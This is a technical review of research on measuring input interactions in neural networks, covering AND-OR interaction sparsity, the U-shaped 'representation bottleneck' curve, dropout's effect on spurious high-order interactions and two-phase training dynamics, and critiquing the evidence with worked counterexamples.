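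The network's output doesn't show which part is AND and which is OR, so Li and Zhang set v_and(S) = v(S)/2 + p(S) and v_or(S) = v(S)/2 − p(S), where p(S) is a free number for each masking. They then look for the values of p that minimize the total absolute weight of all the terms. This kind of objective, called a lasso, tends to push many weights to exactly zero. The five-word OR has a total weight of 31 in AND terms and 1 as an OR term, so the fit uses the OR term.

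The fit also lets h(S) differ from v(S) by up to a small tolerance ε on every masking. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 2% of the average gap between the output on the full input and the output with all variables masked. They call an interaction *salient* if its absolute weight is greater than ε.

### Ten inputs at a time

Fitting the model requires the network's output for all 2^n ways of masking the n variables, so n has to be small. Zhang and colleagues used ten variables for images and text and nine for three-dimensional shapes. For 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, one per category, they divided the output of an early network layer into a grid of 25 blocks and used the ten with the highest average activation as variables. The other 15 stayed visible. In 100 sentences on topics such as monetary policy and public health, they picked meaningful words or phrases by hand and measured the log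 odds of the language model's next token. The shapes were motorbikes made of points, with annotated parts such as the seat and the front wheel as variables.

Zhang and colleagues tested VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet on the images, PointNet on the shapes, and Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ten variables allow about 2,000 AND and OR terms, and nine allow about 1,000. The average number of salient terms ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across networks and did not clearly rise or fall with model size. They then kept only the 100 largest terms for each input and added a constant. This shortened model predicted the outputs on all the masked inputs with an R squared of 0.997.

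Other papers give similar counts. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, found 20 to 80 salient interactions per input in networks for tables, images and shapes. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, found 21.8 per image of a handwritten digit and 45.6 per image in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) puts the typical maximum at about 50, and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* reports 50 to 150 per prompt for language models. The papers use different thresholds for counting an interaction (Li and Zhang used 5% of the largest interaction), so the counts are only roughly comparable.

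### How surprising a short list is

Only the small number of large weights can be a finding, because the full model is guaranteed to match the network. Dividends reproduce any table of 2^n outputs exactly, even a table of random numbers. Ren, Li and colleagues relied on this when they tuned the baseline values to get sparser dividends. Each new baseline changes the masked outputs and the dividends, but the match stays exact. The AND-OR model has even more freedom, with 2,046 weights for 1,024 outputs when there are ten inputs.

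The fitting method also accounts for some of this sparsity. Even a table of random numbers has a best exact fit in which about half the weights are zero, because a linear problem of this type never needs more nonzero weights than it has equations. That still leaves about a thousand nonzero weights, so the method alone cannot explain an average of 79, let alone 10.

But a short list of salient terms may contain few interactions. A network that only added up the effects of ten inputs would have ten salient terms, all of order one, so the low-end average of 10.2 is compatible with almost no interaction. The R squared also needs to be compared with that of an ordinary regression on the same outputs, using ten single inputs and their 45 pairs (56 coefficients including the constant). This would show how much the 100 AND and OR terms add. If the regression's R squared were also close to 1, the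 good match would be evidence that the function is mostly low-order, but not specifically that it follows AND and OR rules.

The choice of variables shortens the list further. When a phrase of several words is treated as one variable, interactions among those words are not counted. In the image experiments, a joint effect of two chosen blocks and one of the 15 visible blocks counts as a pairwise interaction, because the visible block is never masked. Results for ten variables also don't establish how many strong interactions a network has among 300 words.

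### From average outputs to a bound

Ren, Gao and colleagues tried to explain why only a few interactions should be strong. Their proof assumes that there are no interactions above some maximum order, which is the case if the network's high-order derivatives vanish. Its other two assumptions concern ū(m), the average output over all maskings that keep exactly m of the n inputs, minus the output with everything masked. The first is that ū(m) does not fall as m increases, so on average the network becomes no less confident as more inputs are kept. The second limits how sharply confidence can drop as inputs are masked. For some constant p, ū(m') must be at least (m'/m)^p times ū(m) whenever m' is smaller than m.

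The averages are tied to the dividends by a counting argument. Let A(k) be the sum of all dividends of order k. A random choice of m inputs contains a given set of k inputs with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. Therefore

ū(m) = Σ A(k) C(m,k)/C(n,k), summed over k from 1 to m.

The n averages determine the n sums A(k). If the averages behave as assumed, each sum grows no faster than about n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction term. The number of possible interactions, by contrast, grows exponentially with n.

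The sums can be used to bound the number of strong interactions. Let η be the fraction of the dividends' total absolute value that remains after positive and negative dividends of the same order cancel. The absolute values of the dividends of order k then add up to |A(k)|/η. If a dividend counts as strong when its absolute value is at least τ, at most |A(k)|/(ητ) dividends of order k are strong.

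Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the assumptions on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. The average p was between 1.1 and 1.2, so keeping half the words preserved at least about 44% of the gain in output. The average output rose steadily for 85% to 90% of the sentences. Out of 1,024 possible interactions, the bound averaged between 184 and 293, and the actual numbers of salient interactions were between 29 and 51. The assumption about high orders excluded only the interaction among all ten words, because the researchers set the maximum order to nine. Sentences that broke the monotonicity assumption had more salient interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but still far fewer than 1,024.

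The assumptions exclude, for example, the ReLU unit with ten inputs and a threshold of 5 described in the discussion of activation functions. It has 386 nonzero dividends. Its average output never falls as masked inputs are restored, but it is still zero with five of the ten inputs present, so confidence collapses under masking. Ren, Gao and colleagues list parity, periodic functions and random noise in the outputs as cases where the dividends need not be sparse.

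Cheng and colleagues note that the 2024 proof does not cover AND and OR terms used together. The 2026 proof does, and it assumes only that the curve of average outputs rises with the number of visible inputs and that its slope changes by at most C/n from one step to the next, for some constant C. Zhang and colleagues define M as the smallest total of the absolute order-by-order sums, AND and OR together, that reproduces the curve to within ε. Their bound on the number of salient interactions is M/(ηε), where η is now the uncancelled fraction for all orders and both types of term.

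Suppose the average output rises in equal steps from 0, with every input masked, to 1, with none masked. Single-input terms that add up to 1 reproduce this curve, so M is about 1. With ε at 0.02, the bound is 50/η. Zhang and colleagues measured an average η of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, which gives bounds of about 130 and 200. About 3% of the language samples and 13% of the image samples had an η of 0.1 or less, which gives a bound of at least 500. If η is less than about 0.024, the bound exceeds the number of possible terms and so gives no information.

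The two conditions don't restrict η. In any network with ten inputs, we can add 5 to the dividends of half of the 252 sets of five inputs and subtract 5 from those of the other half. These changes cancel on average at every number of visible inputs, so the average outputs stay the same. The altered network meets both conditions exactly as well as the original did, but it can have hundreds of strong interactions. Smooth, rising averages therefore do not by themselves make interactions sparse.

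Computing η also requires fitting all the interactions, after which one can simply count the large ones. The theorem explains how well-behaved averages limit the total weight of the interactions, given that positive and negative ones cancel only partly. Why they cancel only partly in trained networks is still unexplained.

How the number of strong interactions grows with input length is also unclear. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, state the limit as roughly n² divided by the threshold. This is far smaller than 2^n, but it grows as fast as the number of pairs. For a long text, a list of that length would be mathematically sparse but far too long to read.

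### Several short lists for one network

Even when a short list exists, it may not be the only one. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) fitted the AND-OR model twice to the same language model (BERT, trained to classify film reviews) on the same sentence, changing only the starting point of the search for p. Of the 100 strongest interactions from each run, only 21% were the same.

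Chen and colleagues attribute this to local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. But the total absolute weight is a convex function of p, so it has no such minima. Either the searches stopped too early, or many different lists have almost the same total weight.

A small example shows that exact ties are possible. Let the output be m₁ + m₂, so that two inputs contribute 1 each and do not interact. Two single-input terms of weight 1 describe this, with a total weight of 2. An AND term and an OR term over the pair, each of weight 1, describe it equally well, because only the OR term applies when one input is present and both terms apply when both inputs are present. The total weight is again 2, so a description with no interactions ties on the objective with one made only of interactions. Such ties occur whenever two inputs change the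 output in the same direction, even if by different amounts.

This is a more serious problem for the programme than the small number of variables. A salient AND or OR term in a fitted list may reflect a choice between equivalent descriptions, in which case it is hard to say that the network itself computes it. Dividends without OR terms avoid this problem because they are unique once the baseline is fixed, but they need many terms to represent every redundancy. Zhang and colleagues concede that AND-OR interactions "are not the only possible representation" of what a network has learned, and describe them as a lens on it.

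Chen and colleagues responded by fitting several networks at once. For each set of inputs, their objective mainly penalises the largest weight that the set has in any of the networks. Once one network has a strong interaction on a set, the others can have it too while adding little to the penalty. This makes the lists more alike, but the agreement comes partly from the objective.

### The same interactions in other inputs and networks

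In their paper on symbolic concepts, Li and Zhang considered whether a dividend might be "just a mathematical transformation" with no further meaning. They argued that meaningful interactions should recur across inputs and across networks. For most of their tasks, the 30 to 100 most frequent interactions covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones in an average input. Between two networks trained for the same task, 50% to 95% of the salient interactions recurred, and the strongest recurred most often. For randomly chosen sets, the figure was usually below 5%.

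The random comparison is too easy to beat, however, because most possible sets of inputs are medium-sized, while strong interactions in trained networks tend to involve few inputs. Ten inputs form only 55 sets of one or two. If two networks each had 30 salient interactions, all among these 55 sets, they would share more than half of them by chance. A better comparison would use random sets with the same mix of sizes as the salient interactions.

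The dictionaries in the 2026 study raise a similar question. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 CelebA faces with glasses, divided into nine parts, and 100 ShapeNet motorbikes. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average face and 68.7% in an average motorbike. Nine parts form 45 sets of one or two members, or 90 possible entries if each set can appear as an AND and as an OR. A dictionary of 100 can hold all of them, so high coverage would follow automatically if nearly all salient interactions involved only one or two parts. The motorbike result is hard to judge for the same reason.

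Li and Zhang's test with corrupted data is more persuasive. They trained networks to locate a device from wireless signal strength, and gave some of the training examples wrong labels. With more wrong labels, a dictionary of a given size covered less of the networks' interactions, and noise in the inputs had the same effect. The algebra is identical in all these cases, so recurrence depends at least partly on what the network learned. In another test, they coloured bird photographs so that colour alone was enough to classify them, and the networks then had relatively little weight in interactions of more than one patch.

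For language models, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model built on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. Sharing was greatest among interactions of orders one and two. They extracted shared interactions with Chen and colleagues' procedure, whose joint objective may have raised the measured sharing. They also chose a next token that both models ranked first, which excludes cases where the models' top predictions differ.

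*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* extends the comparison to fifteen open models. The shared interactions mostly raise the score of the predicted token and account for most of that score. The unshared ones are more numerous, involve more words and largely cancel one another, though on some prompts they dominate. The paper interprets the unshared interactions as mostly noise. The results are consistent with this, but an unstable fit would also produce many interactions that differ between models.

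No other group seems to have repeated these measurements. The 21% overlap, the result that most undermines the idea of a unique list, also comes from Zhang's group. Kang, Butler and their colleagues work independently and also rely on sparsity, but in the Fourier basis. A function can be sparse in one basis and not in another.

### Orders before and after training

In well-trained networks, the salient interactions are mostly of low order. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) describes their strength as decaying from order one upwards. Ren, Gao and colleagues found that individual high-order interactions were usually close to zero in their three language models, and Zhang and colleagues found too few interactions of orders eight to ten to draw firm conclusions about them. If training continues into overfitting, middle- and high-order interactions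 grow stronger.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues also computed AND and OR interactions for untrained image, text and shape networks, however, and found most of the strength in the middle orders. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) derives this pattern by assuming that the weights of all sets are random numbers with the same spread. The strength at each order is then proportional to the number of sets of that order. With ten inputs, about two thirds of all sets have four, five or six members, so the strength peaks in the middle even though the assumption treats all orders alike.

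This is compatible with the low-order bias that Yang and Salman calculated for random networks, because their result concerns Fourier coefficients, and weak high-order coefficients can produce strong dividends. Chen and colleagues show that noise is amplified in a similar way. If the errors in the masked outputs are independent, the error variance of a dividend of order k is 2^k times that of a single output, so at order ten the typical error is 32 times as large.

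The shift from middle to low orders is good evidence that training changes which interactions a network has, but weaker evidence that training makes them sparse. Ren, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the interaction strengths at every stage of training to compare how they were distributed over orders. This comparison does not give the number of salient interactions before and after training. Counting salient interactions in the same architecture with random weights would directly test whether sparsity comes from learning, if the count used the same inputs and a threshold relative to the random network's own output range.

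## How the effect of a pair changes with the amount of context

A dividend describes a set of inputs when all the others are masked. Deng and colleagues instead measure the joint effect of two inputs while varying how many of the others are visible. They find that this effect is strong when almost all or almost none of the other inputs are masked, and much weaker in between. They think the middle range is hard for networks to learn. But functions with very different interactions can produce the same curve of effect strength against context, and so can outputs with no structure at all.

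### Averaging over contexts

Let Δ(i,j,K) be the joint effect of inputs i and j when a set K of other inputs, called the context, stays visible. It is the usual subtraction for a pair, with K present in all four masked outputs. With n inputs, there are C(n−2,m) contexts of size m, where C(a,b) is again the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Let I_m(i,j) be the average of Δ(i,j,K) over all contexts of size m. The strength at context size m is the average absolute value of I_m(i,j) over pairs and examples. J(m) is this strength divided by its average over all context sizes.

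J therefore averages 1 for every network. It shows how interaction strength is spread over context sizes but not the total strength, so a nearly additive network and one full of interactions can have the same curve. Opposite effects can also cancel, because the absolute value is taken after averaging over contexts. If a pair raises the score by 5 in half the contexts of size m and lowers it by 5 in the other half, it adds nothing to J(m).

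### The U-shaped curve

Deng and colleagues first reported the curve in their 2021 paper, which was published at a conference in 2022. They found it in image classifiers and in small networks trained on two tables, one with 12 columns and one with 10. J was usually high when less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the inputs were visible, and low when about half were.

Deng and colleagues published the latest version of the claim in December 2025. Their paper adds five vision transformers, five networks for three-dimensional point clouds, and four language transformers (BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet and ALBERT) on three text classification tasks. All of them show the U by the tenth epoch of training and keep it until the end. The paper calls this a universal bottleneck, which seems too strong for language because the four text models are small classifiers that predate today's chatbots.

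Computing J exactly for images would take far too much computation, so Deng and colleagues estimated it by sampling. In the 2021 paper, they divided each image into 16 × 16 patches and used 50 correctly classified images, 200 pairs of patches in each, and 100 random contexts for each pair at each of 13 context sizes. Drawing new contexts changed the estimates by less than 5%. They only used pairs of patches that were close together, because neighbouring patches tend to interact more strongly, so the image curves give little information about interactions between distant parts of a picture.

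According to the 2021 paper, people recognise little from a few scattered patches, learn a lot from half an image, and gain almost nothing from the last few patches, whereas networks extract little from a half-visible image. The paper reports no experiment with people, and its conclusion about networks doesn't follow from J. If every patch added the same amount to the score, all joint effects would be zero, yet the network would extract as much from the patches added midway as from any others.

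### A theorem about averaged gradients

The explanation in both papers starts from an exact formula for the output on the full input:

v(N) = v(∅) + Σ [v({i}) − v(∅)] + Σ (n−m−1)/(n(n−1)) I_m(i,j).

The first sum runs over single inputs, and the second over all ordered pairs and all context sizes. A training step moves the network's weights along the gradient of the output, so the step splits into the same pieces. Deng and colleagues define the learning strength at context size m as the typical length of the piece that belongs to one pair. Their Theorem 1 states that this length is proportional to

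(n−m−1)/√C(n−2,m).

The numerator is the weight of I_m in the formula for the output. The square root appears because the average of M independent random numbers with mean zero is typically 1/√M times as large as one of them, where M is the number of contexts. There is one context at m = 0 and one at m = n−2, but an enormous number in the middle, where the gradients from different contexts largely cancel.

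The theorem assumes that the gradient of Δ averages to zero over pairs and contexts. To test this, Deng and colleagues projected the gradients of a ResNet-18 onto their five main directions and found means that were small relative to the spread. The proof in the appendix also assumes that the gradients from different contexts are independent, and most of the argument depends on this assumption. But two contexts that each show half of an image share about half of their patches. They also surround the same pair, which may have a consistent effect of its own. Averaging over contexts does not remove such an effect, and the overall mean can still be zero if the effect is positive for some pairs and negative for others.

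The formula's predicted learning strength also falls much too fast with context if n is the actual number of inputs. With 256 patches, the predicted strength at a context of 13 patches is less than a ten-billionth of its value with no context. Deng and colleagues therefore replace n with a much smaller number n′ when they compare the formula with measured curves, arguing that networks represent their inputs redundantly. The adjusted formula matches the curves closely, but n′ is a free parameter.

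The theorem treats the spread of the gradients along the first direction as constant, which is a problem when n′ is small. In the ResNet-18 test, after 40 epochs, the spread was 0.40 with 5% of the patches visible, 0.87 with half and 1.55 with 95%. Deng and colleagues call this difference negligible compared with the change in the square root. That is true for n = 256, but for n′ = 8 the square root never exceeds 4.5, so the nearly fourfold change in spread matters about as much.

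The right side of the U is also hard to explain with the formula. The learning strength at m = n′−2 is 1/(n′−1) of its value at m = 0, and for whole numbers the curve turns upward at the end only if n′ is at least 7. When there is an upturn, the right end is therefore at most a sixth as high as the left. Equally strong joint effects at both ends need another explanation, such as gradients that grow with context.

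### Training for chosen context sizes

Deng and colleagues also designed two additional loss terms that make a network favour or avoid certain context sizes. Draw a random set S₁ with a fraction r₁ of the inputs, and a larger random set S₂ that contains S₁ and has a fraction r₂. Then average

Δu = v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) v(S₁)

over many such draws. Single-input effects grow in proportion to the number of visible inputs, so the rescaling cancels them. Apart from a constant, what remains is a weighted sum of the I_m, with weights that rise until m is about r₁n and then fall to zero near r₂n. The promoting loss trains the network to classify correctly from Δu alone. The suppressing loss pushes the prediction based on Δu towards equal probabilities for all classes.

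Promoting interactions in the range from 0.3n to 0.7n gave networks whose J peaks in the middle. A VGG-16 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had a test accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 90.5% under normal training. An AlexNet trained this way on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had 53.9%, compared with 56.0%. Networks can evidently use strong joint effects in half-visible images when they are trained to do so, so the U shape does not reflect a limit on what they can represent. The experiment also shows that J depends on what a network learns, at least when the loss is designed to change J.

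Suppressing the range from 0.7n to n gave a low-context network, and suppressing the range from 0 to 0.5n gave a high-context one. The losses for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Network | Training loss | Test loss minus training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Low-context | 0.093 | 0.384 |
| Normal | 0.004 | 0.580 |
| High-context | 0.004 | 0.761 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that low-context networks generalise better but fit the training data less well, while high-context networks fit best and generalise worst. The results for image networks only partly support this. In four comparisons, the high-context network never fitted the training data better than the normal one, and on Tiny-ImageNet it fitted slightly worse. Test accuracies for low- and high-context networks stayed within three percentage points of those for normally trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the low-context AlexNet had lower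 test loss than the normal one but slightly lower accuracy, which suggests that suppression mostly made its wrong answers less confident.

The differences in robustness are larger. Deng and colleagues attacked networks for tabular data by altering their inputs to cause errors. On census data, the five-layer network's accuracy under attack was 42.4% for the low-context version, 38.2% with normal training, 15.9% for the middle version and 7.3% for the high-context version. On a dataset for detecting commercials in television news, the corresponding accuracies were 29.8%, 27.0%, 23.7% and 22.0%.

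It is less clear that context size causes these differences. When r₁ is zero, the ratio r₂/r₁ is undefined, so Deng and colleagues use v(S₂) − v(∅) instead, which does include single-input effects. Suppressing the range from 0 to 0.5n therefore trains a network to reach no clear decision whenever a random half of its input is missing. Such a network has to base its decision on what the other half adds, and that alone could make it fragile.

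The same loss affects their test of whether networks use an object's overall structure. The test compares accuracy on images with random patches masked and on images with only the outer patches masked. High-context networks did much better on the outer-masked images, which Deng and colleagues interpret as evidence of structural knowledge. But the suppressing loss had trained these networks to be undecided on randomly masked images and not specifically on outer-masked ones, so some of the gap would appear even in a network that had learned nothing more about structure.

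### The curves of known functions

For simple functions, the curve can be worked out by hand. For example, if v contains only single-input and pairwise effects, Δ(i,j,K) is the same for every K, so the curve is flat.

Now suppose the output is 1 if k particular inputs are all visible and 0 otherwise, which is a product of k inputs, or an AND. For two of these inputs, Δ is 1 if K contains the other k−2 and 0 if it does not. The share of contexts of size m that contain them is

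C(m,k−2)/C(n−2,k−2),

so for k above 2 the curve rises with context. An OR of k inputs gives the mirror image. There Δ is −1 if K contains none of the other k−2, which happens in a share C(n−2−m,k−2)/C(n−2,k−2) of the contexts, and the curve falls.

Finally, suppose the masked outputs have no structure, so that every v(S) is an independent random number with standard deviation s. A trained network always gives the same output for the same mask, but its outputs can vary irregularly from one mask to the next, which has the same effect on J. Each Δ combines four outputs and has a standard deviation of 2s. For a given pair, the Δs from different contexts of the same size never share a masked output, so their average over all contexts of size m has a standard deviation of exactly 2s/√C(n−2,m), which is again U-shaped as a function of m.

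The table gives the strength as a percentage of each curve's largest value for n = 12, the number of columns in the census data. The last row uses the formula from Theorem 1 with n kept at 12.

| Function | m = 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AND of four inputs | 0 | 0 | 7 | 22 | 47 | 80 | 100 |
| OR of four inputs | 100 | 80 | 47 | 22 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
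| AND of four plus OR of four others | 100 | 80 | 53 | 44 | 53 | 80 | 100 |
| Independent noise | 100 | 32 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 32 | 100 |
| Theorem 1 | 100 | 29 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Noise falls to 6% at m = 5 because there are 252 contexts of that size and 1/√252 is 0.063. Theorem 1 has the same square root because its proof applies the same calculation to gradients. The argument works for any quantity that varies independently across contexts with mean zero, even if it is unrelated to training.

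The sum of an AND and an OR also gives a U-shaped curve, but a shallower one. If the two use the same four inputs, their opposite signs cancel and the curve drops to zero at m = 5. A network could therefore show a complete "bottleneck" while computing an AND and an OR of four inputs perfectly. The pair's joint effect changes sign as the context goes from empty to full, so the zero doesn't mean that the network is missing anything at intermediate context sizes.

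A flat curve is just as ambiguous, because both a sum of pairwise effects and a function of the highest possible order can produce one. For example, the parity of all 12 inputs, coded as +1 and −1, gives each pair a joint effect of 4 in every context with an even number of inputs and −4 in every context with an odd number. The absolute value is always 4, so J is flat.

The image experiments used 100 random contexts for every context size strictly between the two ends, so independent noise of constant size would drop to 10% of its end value at 0.05n and stay there until 0.95n. Such noise alone would not explain a curve that keeps declining gradually between 0.05n and 0.5n. That decline could come from real interactions or from irregularities that similar masks share.

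### Untrained networks and other controls

Because so many functions give a U-shaped curve, the shape alone doesn't show that networks are biased towards learning some joint effects over others. A first control would be to estimate a noise floor by shuffling each example's masked outputs among all masks that keep the same number of inputs, then recomputing the strength at each context size before normalising it. Any strength above this floor would have to depend on which inputs are visible. Networks with random weights would show how much of the curve exists without training, and networks trained on shuffled labels would show how much appears when the inputs carry no information about the labels.

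Neither the 2021 paper, including its appendices, nor the main text of the 2025 extension includes a noise floor or shuffled labels. A U-shape present by the tenth epoch may have existed before training, in which case difficulty in learning could not have created it.

Ren and colleagues found that the dividends in untrained networks are concentrated in the middle orders. This does not settle the question, because independent random outputs would produce both that pattern and a U-shaped J. With ten inputs and random outputs, the total strength of the dividends peaks at order six, while J is lowest in the middle.

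The two measures are harder to reconcile in trained networks. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* reports that ordinary training leaves mainly low-order dividends. If only single inputs and pairs were left, J would flatten, but Deng and colleagues find that it keeps its U shape until the last epoch. Part of the discrepancy may come from the inputs, since the dividend studies mask about ten selected variables, while J for images covers the whole grid of patches. The weaker higher-order interactions that survive training may also be enough to keep J from flattening.

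Graph neural networks would be a good further test of Theorem 1. They pass information along the links between items, such as the bonds between atoms in a molecule. *Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks from Multi-order Interactions* (2022) studies how well they capture pairwise interactions in contexts of different complexity, and notes that different graph tasks require different ranges of interaction between nodes. If the useful context size also differs between tasks, the curves should differ too. Theorem 1 instead predicts weak interactions at medium context sizes for every task, because the shape of its curve depends only on the number of inputs.

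## Learned structure and fitted noise

Some interactions in a trained network come from regularities in the data, and others come from accidents of the training sample. To isolate the second kind, Lengerich and colleagues (2021) trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 1,500 examples with random targets independent of the inputs. Each example had 25 inputs, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The networks still learned interactions, all of them spurious.

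The interactions were measured by fitting decision trees to the network's outputs. The first trees could split on only one input, the next could use two inputs to fit what the first trees had missed, and so on. On networks with a known interaction, this method overstated high-order interactions when it had only 100 outputs to fit, and became more accurate with 1,000 and 10,000.

At higher orders, there are more combinations of inputs that can correlate with the target by chance. Twenty-five inputs form 300 pairs, 2,300 triples and 12,650 sets of four. With 1,500 examples, the strongest accidental correlation between the target and a single input is typically about 0.05, but the strongest one with a product of four inputs is about 0.10. Lengerich and colleagues add that estimates of interactions become less precise as the order rises, while real effects probably become weaker. At some order,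 a search is more likely to find a spurious effect than a real one.

### Dropout and the order of an effect

Dropout sets a new random selection of a network's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step. Suppose it sets each input to zero with probability p, and the network contains the term b·x₁x₂…x_k. The product is zero unless all k inputs are kept, which happens with probability (1−p)^k, so the term shrinks on average to (1−p)^k of its full size. At p = 0.5, this leaves half of a single-input effect but only a sixteenth of a four-way interaction.

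The gradient shrinks by the same factor. If the target is c·x₁x₂…x_k, the average update to b is proportional to (1−p)^k (c−b), which is why Lengerich and colleagues call (1−p)^k an effective learning rate. When dropout acts on hidden units, k is the number of hidden units instead of inputs. The average update is zero only when b equals c, so when the target is a single interaction, dropout slows learning but doesn't change the final value of b.

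Dropout does change the end point of training when several effects can explain the same examples. Suppose x₁ and x₂x₃x₄ happen to be equal throughout the training sample, and the target equals them both. Without dropout, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. With p = 0.5, the best weights are 14/15 for the single input and 8/15 for the triple, so dropout gives more weight to the simpler effect.

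On the pure-noise data, dropout reduced the spurious effects, especially the high-order ones. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar but modest effect, and at strengths above 0.2 the networks learned only a constant. Stopping training early worked well with dropout because the networks learned simple functions first and dropout further delayed the complex ones.

If dropout mainly suppresses interactions, the best rate should be lower when the data contain real interactions. To test this, Lengerich and colleagues added k random inputs between 0 and 1 to each document in a standard collection with 20 categories. They moved documents whose new inputs all exceeded 0.5 into a 21st category. The best dropout rates were 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125 for k = 1, 2 and 3. For New York bicycle rentals, where demand depends jointly on hourly, daily and weekly cycles, the best rate was zero.

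These results fit the theory, but the test does not isolate interaction order. The 21st category contains half the documents when k is 1 and an eighth when k is 3, so the mixture of tasks also changed with k. The planted rule also consists mostly of effects of lower order than k. When it requires three inputs to exceed 0.5, single inputs account for three sevenths of its variance, pairs for another three sevenths, and the triple for one seventh. The bicycle dataset is large, and large datasets need less regularisation whatever interactions they contain.

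Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023) later found a similar effect with another kind of randomness. In *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, they studied networks in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a number. They approximated such a network by an ordinary one with noise in its inputs and early layers, and proved that this noise makes high-order dividends harder to learn. In their experiments, Bayesian networks had weaker high-order dividends than standard networks. They note that a Bayesian network can still learn complex interactions if the task requires them, but training must then make the weights less uncertain. Randomness therefore makes high-order interactions harder to learn, whether they are real or spurious.

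### Two phases of training

Zhang's group uses this sensitivity to noise to explain the whole course of training. In the group's 2024 study, Ren and colleagues tracked AND and OR interactions through training. In the untrained networks, the interactions peaked at middle orders. During the first phase of training, middle- and high-order interactions shrank and low-order ones grew. During the second phase, interactions of higher and higher order returned. This phase began at about the time the gap between test and training loss started to widen, the usual sign of overfitting.

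Their model treats learning as a regression. The data are the finished network's outputs on all 2^n maskings of one example, and the unknowns are the dividends. Each dividend has a switch that turns it on when all its inputs are present, and noise with variance 2^k σ² disturbs the switch of a dividend of order k. For a single dividend with final value w*, the average squared error is

2^(−k) (w* − w)² + 2^k σ² w²,

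because a random masking keeps all k inputs with probability 2^(−k). The best estimate is

w = w*/(1 + 4^k σ²).

With σ = 0.1, the dividend is 96% of its final value at order one, 61% at order three and 2% at order six. If σ falls to 0.01, the sixth-order dividend rises to 71% of its final value. With many dividends at once, the solution is a matrix formula with the same tendency.

Ren and colleagues assume that σ falls during training, because random initial weights are pure noise, which learning gradually removes. In their account, the network moves from its random start to the solution for large σ in the first phase, then follows the solution as σ falls in the second.

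The computed strengths at each order match the measured ones well, but this supports the model less than it seems to. Ren and colleagues took w* from the finished network and chose σ at each stage to give the best match, so the model only has to describe the path to a known end point, with a free parameter at every stage. The regression also fits masked versions of an example, which ordinary training does not do. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the final dividends probably include overfitted interactions, so the model does not separate real interactions from spurious ones.

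Independent theory, although it does not involve masking, supports the idea that overfitting comes later. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, found that networks learn useful features and overfit on separate time scales, and that very long training can undo some of the features. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026), one network learns to imitate another, and the higher-order quantities describing the learning network start to change after the first- and second-order ones.

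Late learning can also be useful, so it would be wrong to treat everything a network learns late as noise. In some experiments, a network generalises only long after it has fitted its training examples, a phenomenon called grokking. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes it as an early phase that ends in overfitting, followed by a phase in which the network becomes less sensitive to small changes in its inputs and discards irrelevant information.

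### The shape of noise

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* tests how noise affects the interactions in a trained network. Random changes to the weights of image networks altered the middle orders most, roughly in proportion to the number of possible sets of inputs at each order. Small changes to the images, designed to disrupt the classification, had a similar effect, as did further training to the point of overfitting.

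This shows what noise looks like, but a real rule can also involve five of ten inputs. The paper then splits each network's interactions into two fitted curves, one that declines with order, which it treats as generalisable, and one that peaks in the middle, which it treats as non-generalisable. The split uses only the total strength at each order, so it cannot identify which fifth-order interactions are spurious. The paper concedes that an individual interaction under either curve may be an exception.

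High-order dividends are also less stable when the inputs change slightly. In *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, Liu, Deng and colleagues added weak random noise to images and tabular data and found that the variance of the dividends rose roughly exponentially with order. Their formula for the simplest case is (1 + r²)^k − 1, where k is the order and r is the size of the noise relative to an input's distance from its baseline. For r = 0.1, the result grows almost in proportion to k, from 0.010 at order one to 0.105 at order ten. If the noise in the experiments was comparably weak, most of the steep rise must have another cause.

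### Generalisation by order

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, compared interactions in training and test examples. For each category, they averaged every dividend over the training examples and over the test examples separately. The two sets of averages were less similar for higher-order interactions.

Noise alone can cause such a decline. On Zhou and colleagues' scale, identical sets of averages score 1, and two sets of independent, normally distributed numbers score about 0.17. The score moves towards 0.17 as the averages become noisier, even if the true averages are the same. Comparing two halves of the training examples would show how much of the decline is unrelated to generalisation.

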